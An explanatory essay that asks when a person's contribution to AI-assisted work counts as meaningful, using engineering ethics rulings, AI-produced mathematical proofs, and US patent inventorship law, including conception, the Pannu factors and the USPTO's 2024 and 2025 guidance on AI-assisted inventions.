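# Testing whether the human contribution to AI-assisted work is meaningful

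## What would make a human's part in AI-assisted work meaningful?

AI-assisted work is anything a person produces with the help of an artificial intelligence system, such as a machine part, a mathematical proof, a consultant's report or a loan decision. The person's share can range from supplying the central idea and leaving the tedious work to the software, to typing one request and approving whatever comes back. Patent offices, courts, journals, licensing boards and regulators have reasons to distinguish between these kinds of contribution, and they do so in different ways.

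Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to design a bracket that will hold a pump to a wall. The system returns a drawing with dimensions and a choice of steel, and the engineer reads it, sees nothing odd and signs it. The signature does not show whether the engineer designed the bracket. To judge that, an outsider would want to know where the shape came from, since the engineer may have specified a ribbed plate and left only the arithmetic to the software, or may have just typed "bracket for pump". The outsider would also want to know whether the engineer could explain why the steel will not crack under the pump's vibration, and whether the engineer's thinking affected the drawing, or could have.

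A case before the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is similar to this one. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer uses AI tools on two jobs for the same client. For the first, a report on a groundwater contaminant, the engineer checks the key facts against journal articles and adjusts the wording. For the second, a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, the engineer does a cursory review and alters some parts before handing the plans over. The client then finds that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and omit some safety features that local regulations require.

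The board did not object to AI drafting in itself. It held that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, though it faulted the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. For the plans, it found that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge", the profession's term for personal control over engineering decisions. Under NSPE's definition, someone who only reviews documents after they are prepared, with no involvement in the design, is not in responsible charge. Read strictly, that definition would also cast doubt on whether the engineer was in responsible charge of the report, because most of the checking came after the software had written the draft. In practice, the two jobs differed in how carefully the engineer reviewed the software's work. That is a sensible basis for an ethics ruling, but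 it doesn't establish whose ideas the plans contained, which the board did not need to decide.

### Origination, understanding and direction

A person's part in AI-assisted work can be meaningful in three ways. **Origination** means that the idea, or a decisive part of it, came from the person. **Understanding** means the person can explain the work, say why it should be right and recognise when it is wrong. **Direction** means the person's choices change the result, and the person has the power to alter or stop the work.

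When somebody designs a bracket alone with a pencil, all three usually occur together, so everyday talk of "doing the work" rarely distinguishes them. Delegation separates them, and did so long before AI. An inventor can have the idea without knowing why it works. Wegner (2016), in *To obtain a valid patent, does an Inventor Need to Know Why*, answered no, and quoted the US Supreme Court's statement in *Diamond Rubber* that a patentee may be "baldly empirical, seeing nothing beyond his experiments". A chemist who mixes a new compound and finds that it seals tyres has originated something, even if nobody understands the chemistry.

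Mathematicians now often understand a proof's idea without having originated it. In the spring of 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős and received a proof in response to a single prompt. "I didn't know what the problem was," Price told Scientific American in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. The mathematician Jared Lichtman, who had tried to prove the same conjecture and got stuck, said the raw output was poor and took an expert to interpret. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened the proof to bring out its key insight, and they already see other uses for the method. They understand the idea very well, although it was not theirs. A person can also cause a result while originating, understanding and choosing almost nothing. Without Price there would have been no proof that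 week, but its idea did not come from him, he did not know what the problem was, and his choices went little further than picking it and passing on the answer.

The clearest example of a human contributing only direction comes from information theory. The binary deletion channel is a model of a faulty communication line that drops bits at random and closes up the gaps, so the receiver cannot tell where bits are missing. Nobody has an exact formula for how much information such a line can carry. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) determines the amount to that accuracy for every rate of loss. According to a footnote on its first page, language-model agents worked out the mathematics, planned and ran the numerical checks, went over the proofs and wrote the manuscript, while Papailiopoulos posed the question, steered the research and directed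 the presentation. The numerical certificate was ready 16 days after the recorded start of the project. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026), a survey of AI-assisted results in information theory, cites Papailiopoulos's own account that he did not fully understand the proof.

Whether Papailiopoulos originated the work depends on which idea counts, because he originated the question and the agents produced the argument that answers it. Tian and Narayanan classified 24 results and found that a person had supplied the question to the AI system in every one. If that were enough for origination, some human would pass the test in all 24 cases, including two manuscripts that OpenAI describes as the output of an internal model, and the test would not distinguish between them. To be useful, the test has to require that a person originated the solution or a decisive part of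 it.

People can also understand a system without being able to influence it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, reports that this group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, however well its members understood it.

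A person can be very active in AI-assisted work without directing it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) contrasts a person who enters prompt after prompt and picks a favourite, but only ever chooses among the possibilities the system provides, with a person who hands over most of the execution but still decides the theme, the structure and the standard of success. The second person has directed the work, even though the first has entered more prompts. Similarly, in *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study in scientific software, an AI agent accounted for most of the working time, while the supervising physicist redesigned the architecture, threw out a calibration patch and identified the correct version of a formula. The paper concludes that credit should follow irreplaceability, not volume. It seems right that credit shouldn't follow volume, but irreplaceability is a shaky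 measure because it depends on what the available agents can do. If next year's agent rejects the bad patch unprompted, the physicist's intervention will look replaceable, though the physicist will have done the same thing.

Others need a way to check whether a person understands the work. In 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, under which an engineer who seals AI-assisted work must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in it and reproduce the output without any AI program. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper on AI in scholarship, similarly proposes using a contributor's ability to reconstruct the relevant reasoning as a practical test of whether they still understand the work and can defend it. Reproducing a result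 is harder than following it. Many people can read a proof line by line and spot a bad line even though they could never have found the proof unaided, and they understand it in the sense that matters here.

Origination, understanding and direction also differ in when they can happen. Nothing done later can change who originated the work. As Tian and Narayanan write, "Human verification does not change the origin of the argument." Understanding can come afterwards, as it did for Lichtman and Tao, and it can fade. Direction has to happen while the work can still change. An engineer who signs the bracket drawing on Monday without reading it may study it on Tuesday and come to understand it completely, but that study can't direct the work if the factory has already cut the steel.

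The answer can differ between parts of the same work. Tian and Narayanan suggest looking at components, such as a single lemma (an intermediate result inside a proof), since a short lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. They see no use in percentage splits between human and machine. Measuring by hours, amount of text, number of proof steps or originality would each give a different percentage, and the contributions depend on one another.

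### Credit, responsibility and catching errors

People ask about the human part for different reasons, and the reason decides which of the three matters most.

One reason is to assign credit and ownership. The most formal example is a patent, which is an exclusive right to an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of filing. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, patents offer inventors recognition and possible material reward, and inventors must publish the technical details in return. In US law, an inventor is a human being who conceived the invention, which roughly means that the complete idea formed in that person's mind. When several people worked together, courts use a three-part test, the Pannu factors, to decide who counts as a joint inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)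 treats AI systems as tools, however much they contribute, and does not allow applicants to name them as inventors. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) also tells examiners that the office generally presumes the people named on an application to be the actual inventors. So if the engineer with the bracket applied for a patent, the office would not ordinarily start by asking who thought of the ribs.

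Another reason is to assign responsibility, since somebody has to answer for the bracket if it falls on a passer-by. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors holds the engineer completely responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". But observers tend to give people less credit once they learn that a machine helped. Cao, drawing on earlier work by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, calls the result a credit–blame asymmetry, in which users carry the blame for bad output but share the praise for good output with the system. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) contrasts a peer reviewer, who may remain formally responsible for a judgment they cannot explain, with a creative worker, who may lose credit for a piece they fully understand and stand behind when the AI assistance becomes visible.

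Responsibility can also fall on a person who had no real means of preventing the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside that human's control, and urges lawmakers to avoid pointless scapegoating. An employer can always find someone to sign off on the work, even if that person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to refuse.

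The remaining reason is to catch errors before they do damage. This is the usual argument for human oversight, in which a person monitors or reviews an AI system's output and can intervene. Oversight can decay into rubber-stamping, where the person approves output without examining it or without any real power to reject it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system failed to flag. EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

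A test that works for one of these purposes can fail badly at another. A test of origination rightly gives the chemist credit for the tyre sealant, since nobody else had the idea. But the same chemist may be close to useless as a safeguard, having no theory of when the sealant will fail. Lichtman and Tao are ideal people to check the Erdős proof for flaws, yet a test of origination would overlook them.

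Accepting responsibility for a paper is no better a sign that anyone has checked it. Tian and Narayanan left the verification grade blank for several papers whose authors accepted responsibility without stating that they had checked the whole argument. In the deletion-channel case, they inferred from Papailiopoulos's account that neither a human expert nor a proof-checking program had completely checked the reasoning.

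Catching errors does not always require a person who understands the work. Some of the proofs in the survey, including one that AI systems produced under the authors' high-level direction, have passed Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof. Lean checks the steps more reliably than a tired referee would. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the authors meant to prove, which requires understanding the statement more than the argument. This step is necessary even though it would be odd to credit the person who does it with the theorem.

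Lawyers who study oversight have run into the same difficulty. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the many roles a human beside a machine might play, and want regulators to choose among them deliberately instead of just adding a person and hoping that helps. If a rule requires "a human" without stating a purpose, nobody can tell whether the human is doing the job.

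Inventorship law might offer a general standard, since American courts have long had to decide whose invention something is when the inventor had help. In 1853 the Supreme Court held that the telegraph inventor Samuel Morse lost none of his rights as an inventor by taking advice from people who knew the science. The modern test also depends on what was in a person's mind, which seems much closer to understanding than a signature does. But courts developed it to settle who holds a property right, and they had no reason to ask whether the holder could spot a fault or stop a machine. It is therefore unclear whether the same criteria can be used to judge whether people direct and understand what AI produces.

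## What does patent law require of a human inventor?

American patent law divides inventing into **conception**, in which the inventor forms the complete idea, and **reduction to practice**, in which somebody builds the thing or carries out the method and shows that it works. Filing a patent application that fully describes the invention also counts as reduction to practice. Conception decides who the inventor is, so a person who thinks up a machine in full and hires a workshop to build it is ordinarily its only inventor. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor, and the USPTO's 2025 guidance keeps conception as the test for people who use AI.

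### Conception and the AZT patents

The leading account of conception is the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a dispute over the AIDS drug AZT. Scientists identified HIV as the cause of AIDS in mid-1984, and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began looking for compounds that might stop the virus. HIV is a retrovirus, and the company screened compounds against two retroviruses that infect mice. Janet Rideout, one of its scientists, chose AZT and several other compounds for screening that October. Her colleague Martha St. Clair found that AZT was active against both mouse viruses at low concentrations. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application that explained how to formulate, dose and administer the drug.

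Nobody yet knew whether AZT worked against HIV. Samuel Broder's group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, could test this because it worked with live HIV and a special line of human T-cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. Burroughs Wellcome sent Broder a sample labelled only "Compound S". His colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya tested it in mid-February, and on the 20th Broder phoned the company to report that the compound was active against HIV. Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, then ran the first study in patients and found that the drug could raise their T-cell counts.

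Barr Laboratories, which wanted to sell a generic version of AZT, argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors. If they were, the government would co-own the patents, and Barr had a licence from the government. NIH supported the claim. Its director, Bernadine Healy, said government scientists had made "vital contributions to the discovery of AZT's activity in humans", Citeline reported in *Barr Labs Granted Nonexclusive AZT License by NIH*.

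The court sided with the company on five of its six patents. It held that conception requires "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and that a general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. Burroughs Wellcome began screening with the goal of treating AIDS. By the time Broder telephoned, it had a named compound, a formulation and a range of doses, and Barr conceded that a skilled reader could have followed the draft.

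Barr's main argument was that until somebody tested AZT against HIV, the company had only a hope that it would work. Barr wanted to present evidence that the mouse tests poorly predicted how a drug would do against HIV. The court thought this made no difference, because an inventor does not need to know that the invention will work, or even have good grounds for expecting it to. Finding that out is part of reduction to practice. The inventors had decided on AZT "for whatever reason", and the court did not consider the reason relevant.

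The judges accepted that the NIH scientists, Broder and Mitsuya, were more than a "pair of hands" and that very few other people could have interpreted the results. But their tests were brief and confirmed an idea that was already complete. If the two scientists had needed to change the compound or the way it was given before anything worked, they would have had a much stronger case for being inventors.

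The court was less sure about the sixth patent, which claimed the use of AZT to raise a patient's T-cell count. The record contained no statement by the company's inventors that AZT would do this. The trial judge had considered it an obvious result of stopping the virus. On appeal, the majority said that the inventors must actually have had the idea, and that it was not enough that a skilled person could have thought of it. They had written in their draft that HIV destroys T-cells, which suggested that they did have the idea. But Broder testified that before the patient study nobody knew whether T-cells could recover, and an earlier drug had shown some activity against HIV without apparently raising the count. The court sent the question back for trial.

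Judge Lourie dissented on this point. He said the majority's approach was like treating the use of aspirin for pain and the triggering of aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as two separate inventions. If the treatment always raises T-cell levels, it seems odd to award a share to whoever first notices the rise. Still, the majority's approach shows how literally courts can take the requirement that an inventor have the idea in mind.

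### How large a contribution makes a joint inventor?

When several people shape an idea, a court has to decide which of them contributed enough to count as an inventor. The usual test comes from the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998), a case about plastic lenses for cataract patients. Existing lenses had pointed supports that could snag eye tissue during surgery. Dr Jaswant Pannu designed a lens with a rounded loop at the end of each support and applied for a patent in April 1980. That October, he met William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, who suggested making the lens from a single piece of plastic. Link's company made prototypes, which Pannu successfully implanted in patients. Pannu then filed a further application for the one-piece lens and named himself as the only inventor.

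Years later Pannu sued another manufacturer, Iolab, for infringement, and Iolab replied that the patent was invalid because it left out Link. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider this. The Federal Circuit held that the jury should have considered it, and set out what a joint inventor has to do:

1. contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice;
2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when compared with the whole invention;
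3. do more than tell the real inventors what the field already knows.

A reasonable jury could find that Link had done all of this, even though Link may have contributed only one suggestion at one meeting. Joint inventors don't have to work side by side, contribute equally, or contribute to every claim. Iolab also argued that Link was the *only* inventor, since Pannu had already described the loops in letters to manufacturers. The court rejected that argument because Pannu had brought the loops to a joint project as part of a new whole. It sent the question of whether Link was a joint inventor back to the trial court.

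Taken literally, the words "or reduction to practice" would let Broder and Mitsuya meet the first requirement, since they did much of the work showing that AZT was active against HIV. That appears to conflict with *Burroughs Wellcome*, where the court called conception "the touchstone of inventorship". The earlier opinion offers a way to reconcile the two, which is that experimental work can make someone a joint inventor if it helps the group arrive at the settled idea, but not if it only tests an idea already settled.

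The Federal Circuit decided *Hip, Inc. v. Hormel Foods Corporation* (2023) on the second Pannu factor. Hormel, a food company, was trying to improve its precooked bacon. Starting in July 2007, its staff met with David Howard of Unitherm, a maker of cooking equipment, and tested meat in several kinds of oven. Howard later said that during these meetings and tests he suggested preheating the meat in an infrared oven.

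Hormel then developed a two-step method. The first step preheats the bacon, coating it in melted fat so that condensation can't wash away the salt and flavour. The second step cooks it in another oven, without the charred taste that hot oven surfaces can cause. The patent named four inventors, all of whom had assigned their rights to Hormel. Unitherm, which had become HIP, sued to have Howard added as an inventor. The trial judge agreed because one claim listed an infrared oven as a way of preheating, alongside a microwave oven and hot air.

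The Federal Circuit reversed that decision. It found that the patent's description mentioned infrared only once, as an alternative to the microwave, and that none of the worked examples used it. Microwave ovens appeared throughout the description, the claims and the drawings. The court therefore held that Howard's contribution was "insignificant in quality". Failing any one of the Pannu factors is enough to rule a person out as an inventor, so the court did not decide whether infrared preheating was already well known.

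In its *Petition For Writ* (2023), HIP, Inc. asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the judges had measured the quality of Howard's contribution by how much text the patent gave it, and that Hormel had used his suggestion to widen its broadest claim. The objection to the judges' method is fair, because a patent's owner controls how much text a suggestion gets, and a decisive idea may need only one line. But the result still looks right on the technical facts, since the microwave step was Hormel's tested answer to the condensation problem and the patent included infrared only as a substitute for that step.

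Link and Howard may each have made just one suggestion, but more of the invention depended on Link's. Pannu's main claim required a one-piece lens, whereas anyone could carry out Hormel's method without an infrared oven.

### Help, proof and recognition

Courts allow inventors to use the "services, ideas, and aid" of others while perfecting an invention. The Supreme Court had already applied this principle to Morse's telegraph. The same principle explains why the NIH results counted in Burroughs Wellcome's favour. The inventor does not have to supervise the helpers. Sandra Lehrman of Burroughs Wellcome had suggested starting concentrations to Broder, but the court remarked that she "hardly controlled the conduct of the testing". The principle no longer applies when a helper supplies a significant part of the inventive idea, as Link may have done.

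Because conception happens in the mind, courts require evidence to corroborate an inventor's testimony, preferably a document from the time that would enable a skilled person to make the invention. Burroughs Wellcome's draft patent application was such a document. The company also relied on its plan for the first patient study, which included instructions for doctors to monitor T-cells, but its opponents said that NIH had helped write the plan. The court agreed that this could weaken the plan as evidence, since a document with two authors does not reliably show what either of them had in mind.

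Sometimes an inventor has no definite idea until an experiment succeeds, so conception and reduction to practice happen together. In a 1940 case, two rivals each claimed to have been first to use certain known compounds as insecticides, but neither had known which insects the compounds would kill, or how to apply them, until the tests worked. In later cases, courts rejected scientists' claims to have conceived of a gene before they knew its sequence. AZT was different, because chemists already knew its structure and how to make it.

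An unpredictable field does not by itself delay conception. According to the *Burroughs Wellcome* majority, conception depends on whether the inventor's own idea was still changing, and later failures can show that it was. Judge Lourie objected that a complete idea stays complete even if experiments later show that it doesn't work. That is true, but repeated design changes are still reasonable evidence that the inventor had not settled on a design.

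An inventor must also recognise and appreciate what they have made. Someone has not conceived an invention if they produce a new result by accident and don't notice it. This rule was a minor issue in the long dispute over the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, where the larger question was how much an inventor has to know.

### Must an inventor know that the invention will work?

CRISPR-Cas9 uses RNA to guide a protein, Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the protein then cuts. In June 2012 a team from the University of California, the University of Vienna and Emmanuelle Charpentier's laboratory reported that the system worked in a test tube. The dispute was over who first invented a version with a single guide RNA that works in eukaryotic cells (those with a nucleus, such as animal and plant cells). The Broad Institute had one working by 5 October 2012, so to win, the California side had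 to show that it had conceived the invention earlier. Its best evidence was a witnessed notebook page from 1 March 2012, with a sketch of the components and the label "target DNA in mammalian cell".

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the USPTO, ruled for Broad in 2022, giving great weight to the California scientists' doubts about their experiments. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside in May 2025 because the board had wrongly required the scientists to "know their invention would work to prove conception", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP*. An inventor needs more than a "general hope" but less than certainty. The court told the board to consider whether routine methods would have been enough to complete the invention, whether other laboratories had succeeded, and whether the scientists' doubts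 had led them to change the substance of their original idea.

*A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (Sherkow, 2025) criticises the ruling as self-contradictory and in tension with the doctrine of conception. One source of strain is that the ruling also upheld the board's finding that California's patent applications of May and October 2012 did not show possession of a system that worked in eukaryotic cells, because the field was unpredictable and the applications gave no specific instructions. The law treats what a document shows its readers and what the inventors had in mind as separate questions, but they are hard to answer separately when documents are the main evidence for both.

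The Patent Trial and Appeal Board reconsidered the evidence and ruled for Broad again in its *Decision on Priority* (26 March 2026). California pointed out that several laboratories had edited eukaryotic cells within months of its announcement, and one of its witnesses described the step as "just a matter of trying it". The board replied that those laboratories had more than ordinary skill and that some had altered the guide RNA.

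Meanwhile, zebrafish experiments by California's collaborators had produced "at best" one positive result, which nobody recognised at the time. After a failed attempt with worms, the inventor Martin Jinek wrote in July 2012 that "there are just too many parameters to optimize at this point". Morrison Foerster report in *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* that the board concluded the inventors were still exploring their options and had no definite and permanent idea of what a working system needed.

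The 2025 standard survived, although the side that secured it lost the case. An inventor can conceive an invention while doubting that it will work, but unfinished design work can mean that conception is incomplete. In *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026), Wilson Sonsini noted in April that related contests with two other companies were still paused and that final ownership could take several more years to settle. Contests over who invented first are now rare because US law has favoured the first inventor to file since 2013, but conception still determines who may be named as an inventor.

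### What each rule measures

| Rule | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Conception | Origination of a complete solution, with enough understanding to describe it |
| Significant contribution (first Pannu factor) | Mainly origination |
| Quality compared with the whole invention (second factor) | The size of the person's share in origination |
| More than existing knowledge (third factor) | Whether the contribution was new |
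| Recognition and appreciation | A limited form of understanding: knowing what one has made |
| Simultaneous conception and reduction to practice | When origination happened |
| Use of others' services, ideas and aid | Nothing directly; it protects the originator who delegates |
| Corroboration | Nothing directly; it is a demand for proof |

These rules require less understanding than the phrase "in the mind of the inventor" might suggest. Inventors must know what their invention is and be able to describe it precisely, but they do not have to explain why it should work or be able to tell if it was going wrong. Somebody who had picked AZT on a hunch and written the same draft would have qualified as an inventor. Explaining to the inventors what the field already knew would not have made an expert an inventor too, even one who understood the chemistry far better.

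None of the rules requires an inventor to direct the work. Setting the goal, paying for the research and having the power to cancel it do not make anyone an inventor, and Burroughs Wellcome's scientists were still inventors even though they left the decisive test to NIH. A person's choices count toward inventorship only when they supply part of the solution, as Rideout's choice of AZT did.

Corroboration comes closest to checking what a person actually knew, but it does so indirectly. The court inferred from a detailed draft that five named people had a clear idea in mind. That inference was reasonable in 1985, when a company could hardly have produced such a draft unless somebody there had the idea, but it is weaker if software can write the draft.

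## How have inventorship tests been applied to people who use AI?

Stephen Thaler built an AI system called DABUS and named it as the only inventor on two US patent applications. In April 2020, the USPTO refused to accept a machine as an inventor. Thaler sued, but lost in a district court and again in the Federal Circuit, in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, and the court held that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

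Thaler had named no human inventor, so the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when AI does part of the work. They said the case did not raise the question of "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI". Nearly everyone who uses AI to invent makes inventions of that kind, and in the United States the patent office has so far provided the answers about them.

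### The guidance of February 2024

Under an executive order from President Biden, the USPTO (2024) issued guidance that applied the Pannu factors for joint inventors to a single person working with an AI system. The office accepted that software might do things that would count as inventing if a human did them, but it told examiners to look only at the human's contribution and decide whether it was significant.

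They were to ask this separately for each claim (one of the numbered statements that define what a patent protects). A joint inventor needs to contribute to only one claim. A person working alone with AI had to contribute significantly to every claim, because no other human could be the inventor of the rest. If nobody had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

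The office said there was no "bright-line test" for significance and offered five principles instead:

1. Using an AI system does not stop a person from being an inventor, provided the person contributes significantly.
2. Recognising a problem, or having a general goal, is not conception. Someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be a significant contribution.
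3. Building what the system designed, or recognising that its output is valuable, is not enough by itself. Making a significant contribution to the output can be.
4. Someone who designs, builds or trains an AI system to solve a specific problem could be an inventor of what it produces.
5. Owning or overseeing an AI system does not make a person an inventor.

The office also read the words "or reduction to practice" in the first Pannu factor narrowly, so a person does not satisfy that factor merely by building and testing a design that an AI produced.

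### The toy car and the cancer drug

The office published two worked examples with the guidance. *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024) presented part of the simpler one to the public that March. Ruth and Morgan, engineers at a toy company, need a transaxle, the unit that holds the gears and drives the wheels, for a remote-control car. They ask an AI system for an original design, and it returns one with a casing that splits along a vertical plane. They review it and agree that it should work. They are not inventors, because their prompt only restated the problem and recognising a good answer is not the same as conceiving it.

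In the second scenario, Morgan builds the transaxle exactly as the system drew it and makes the casing from steel. The two engineers are still not inventors, even of a claim that specifies steel. Toy-car makers commonly use steel, so choosing it was an insignificant contribution compared with the whole invention.

In the third scenario, they ask for alternatives, and the system suggests a casing that splits horizontally. They experiment with it, lengthen the casing and move the split into its upper third, and Morgan designs a clip to hold the transmission in place. This time they are inventors of the resulting design, although it began with the system's suggestion.

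*P"Ai"TENTS*, a presentation by law professor McCrackin (2024), also covers a scenario in which Morgan describes the new design to the AI system and asks how to manufacture it, and the system suggests milling the casing from aluminium. Ruth and Morgan count as inventors of a claim to the aluminium version because the claim includes everything in the design they had already created. They remain inventors even though the system suggested the material, whereas choosing steel themselves did not make them inventors of the transaxle that the system had designed.

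The last scenario concerns Maverick, the engineer who oversaw the creation and training of the AI system. Maverick trained it on documents from many fields and knew of no particular problem with toy transaxles, so Maverick is not an inventor either.

These answers seem sensible, but neither example covers the hardest case, in which a person qualifies as an inventor through a well-constructed prompt alone. The second principle allows for this possibility. The engineers in the third scenario qualify because of what they did after the software replied.

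The second example, set out in USPTO's *Example 2*, is about drug discovery. Marisa, a professor, wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated protein but not to the normal version. Her university already has a neural network that predicts how strongly a compound will bind to a protein, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lauren, a data scientist, trained and maintains it. Raghu, an AI expert, uses the network to score about 20,000 known compounds that Marisa pointed him to, and sorts the results. Marisa picks the six compounds that score above 0.67.

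Marisa's postdoctoral fellow, Naz, makes all six compounds and finds that the most promising one also binds to the normal protein, which could cause side effects. Marisa and Naz study the shape of the mutated protein, work out how to change the compound's structure, and arrive at a version that binds more selectively. The university then claims both the new compound and the method of finding and making it.

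Marisa and Naz are the inventors of both claims because they turned the network's output into something new. Marisa remains an inventor even though she asked Raghu for help. The office accepted that running the network, a step in the method claim, could be a significant contribution to conception. But Raghu fails the second Pannu factor because formatting the inputs and sorting the outputs took only ordinary skill. Lauren is not an inventor because she trained the network for general use, without Marisa's problem in mind.

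Raghu becomes an inventor in a different version of the story. He builds a new system, the Molecule Optimizer, that redesigns compounds to make them more likely to succeed as drugs. Marisa chooses five properties that the drug should have, such as low toxicity, and turns their ideal ranges into a mathematical function for the system to maximise. The system then outputs a new compound, which Marisa makes and tests. She and Raghu are both inventors of the compound because they built the system to solve this specific problem.

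This is the most generous result in the examples. Neither Marisa nor Raghu had thought of the compound's structure before the software produced it. They had specified in detail what a good answer would look like. That is more than Ruth and Morgan did with their first prompt, but it still falls short of the "specific, settled idea" that courts require for conception.

IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor of* (2024) predicted ownership disputes over this kind of case, because it can be hard to distinguish a system built for a specific problem from one built for a more general purpose. Otherwise it found the guidance reassuring. It expected almost any valuable AI-assisted invention to involve a significant human contribution, since the most capable systems of the time were built for particular problems or needed creative prompting, and people still had to put the output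 to use. That assumption already looks outdated, because less than two years later a general-purpose chatbot produced Liam Price's proof from a single prompt. A proof is not a patentable machine, but the same thing could probably happen with one.

### The replacement of November 2025

The USPTO withdrew all of this guidance on 28 November 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies. It argued mainly that the Pannu factors exist to decide which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so when one person works with AI there is no joint inventor and the factors do not apply. When two or more people work together, the factors still apply among them.

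For a person working alone with AI, the USPTO went back to the ordinary test of conception. The person must have known every element of the claimed invention. The office compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and said they may "provide services and generate ideas" but are still tools.

The office supported this by citing the principle that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid" of others. A human helper who supplies enough of the idea becomes a joint inventor, but software never can. The office did not say what should happen when a tool produces the decisive idea.

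*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a law-journal article, calls the treatment of AI as a mere laboratory tool a "legal fiction". It argues that the new guidance merges two separate questions: who conceived an invention and who may legally be named as its inventor. This criticism is strong because, even if AI cannot be named as an inventor, the person using it did not necessarily conceive the invention. The article proposes letting the owners of inventions apply for patents without naming an inventor.

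### Did the new guidance lower the bar?

Lawyers disagree about what the new guidance changed. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) described the revision as signaling a "pro-patent, pro-AI landscape". Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, called it a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella, on the blog Patent Docs, compared it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but the referees enforce them differently. The old and new guidance both interpret the same court decisions, and neither could change the law.

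Yet Rich and Borella also warned that inventors may have to prove in court that they conceived "each and every claim element themselves". Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* likewise advised applicants to ensure that a human conceived each element. That would be stricter than the 2024 test, which required only that a person make a significant contribution to each claim.

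The result depends heavily on what it means to conceive something that a machine has suggested. A strict reading requires the person to have originated every element of the claim, while a lenient one requires only that the person end up with a complete and definite idea of the invention, even if they got it from the software. The office withdrew its examples along with the guidance, but they still show how much the two readings differ.

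| Example | USPTO's answer in 2024 | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Morgan request a transaxle and approve it | Not inventors | Not inventors | Inventors |
| They redesign the casing and add a clip | Inventors | Doubtful, as the software suggested the horizontal split | Inventors |
| They accept the software's suggestion of aluminium | Inventors | Not inventors of the aluminium claim | Inventors |
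| Marisa and Naz modify a compound in the laboratory | Inventors | Inventors | Inventors |
| Marisa and Raghu build software that outputs a compound | Inventors | Not inventors | Inventors |

Neither reading is very convincing. The lenient reading would make anyone who read the software's output carefully its inventor, yet understanding a colleague's finished invention does not make a person its inventor. The 2025 guidance also repeats the rule that a general goal is not conception, which would mean little if a person could qualify by stating the goal and reading the answer. The other reading is too strict, because inventors have always combined parts that other people thought of, and Pannu did not have to invent the plastic lens to be an inventor of an improved one.

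Courts will probably take a middle position and ask who solved the problem, which was roughly the aim of the 2024 principles. Noonan, in *AI-Generated Inventions*, still recommends the factors in the withdrawn guidance for assessing conception. He thinks that if people merely request, observe, select, test or implement what the AI produced, there may be no eligible inventor, and the invention could be unpatentable even if it is new and useful.

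### Who checks the names?

The practical effect of either test depends on whether anyone applies it. The USPTO's 2024 guidance presumed that the named inventors were the true ones, but it still told examiners to evaluate the evidence carefully and to reject any claim to which no human had contributed significantly. It also said they could demand information from applicants if they had reason to doubt a named inventor. The 2025 guidance keeps the presumption, and the only inventorship rejection it spells out is for applications that name an AI system or other non-human as an inventor.

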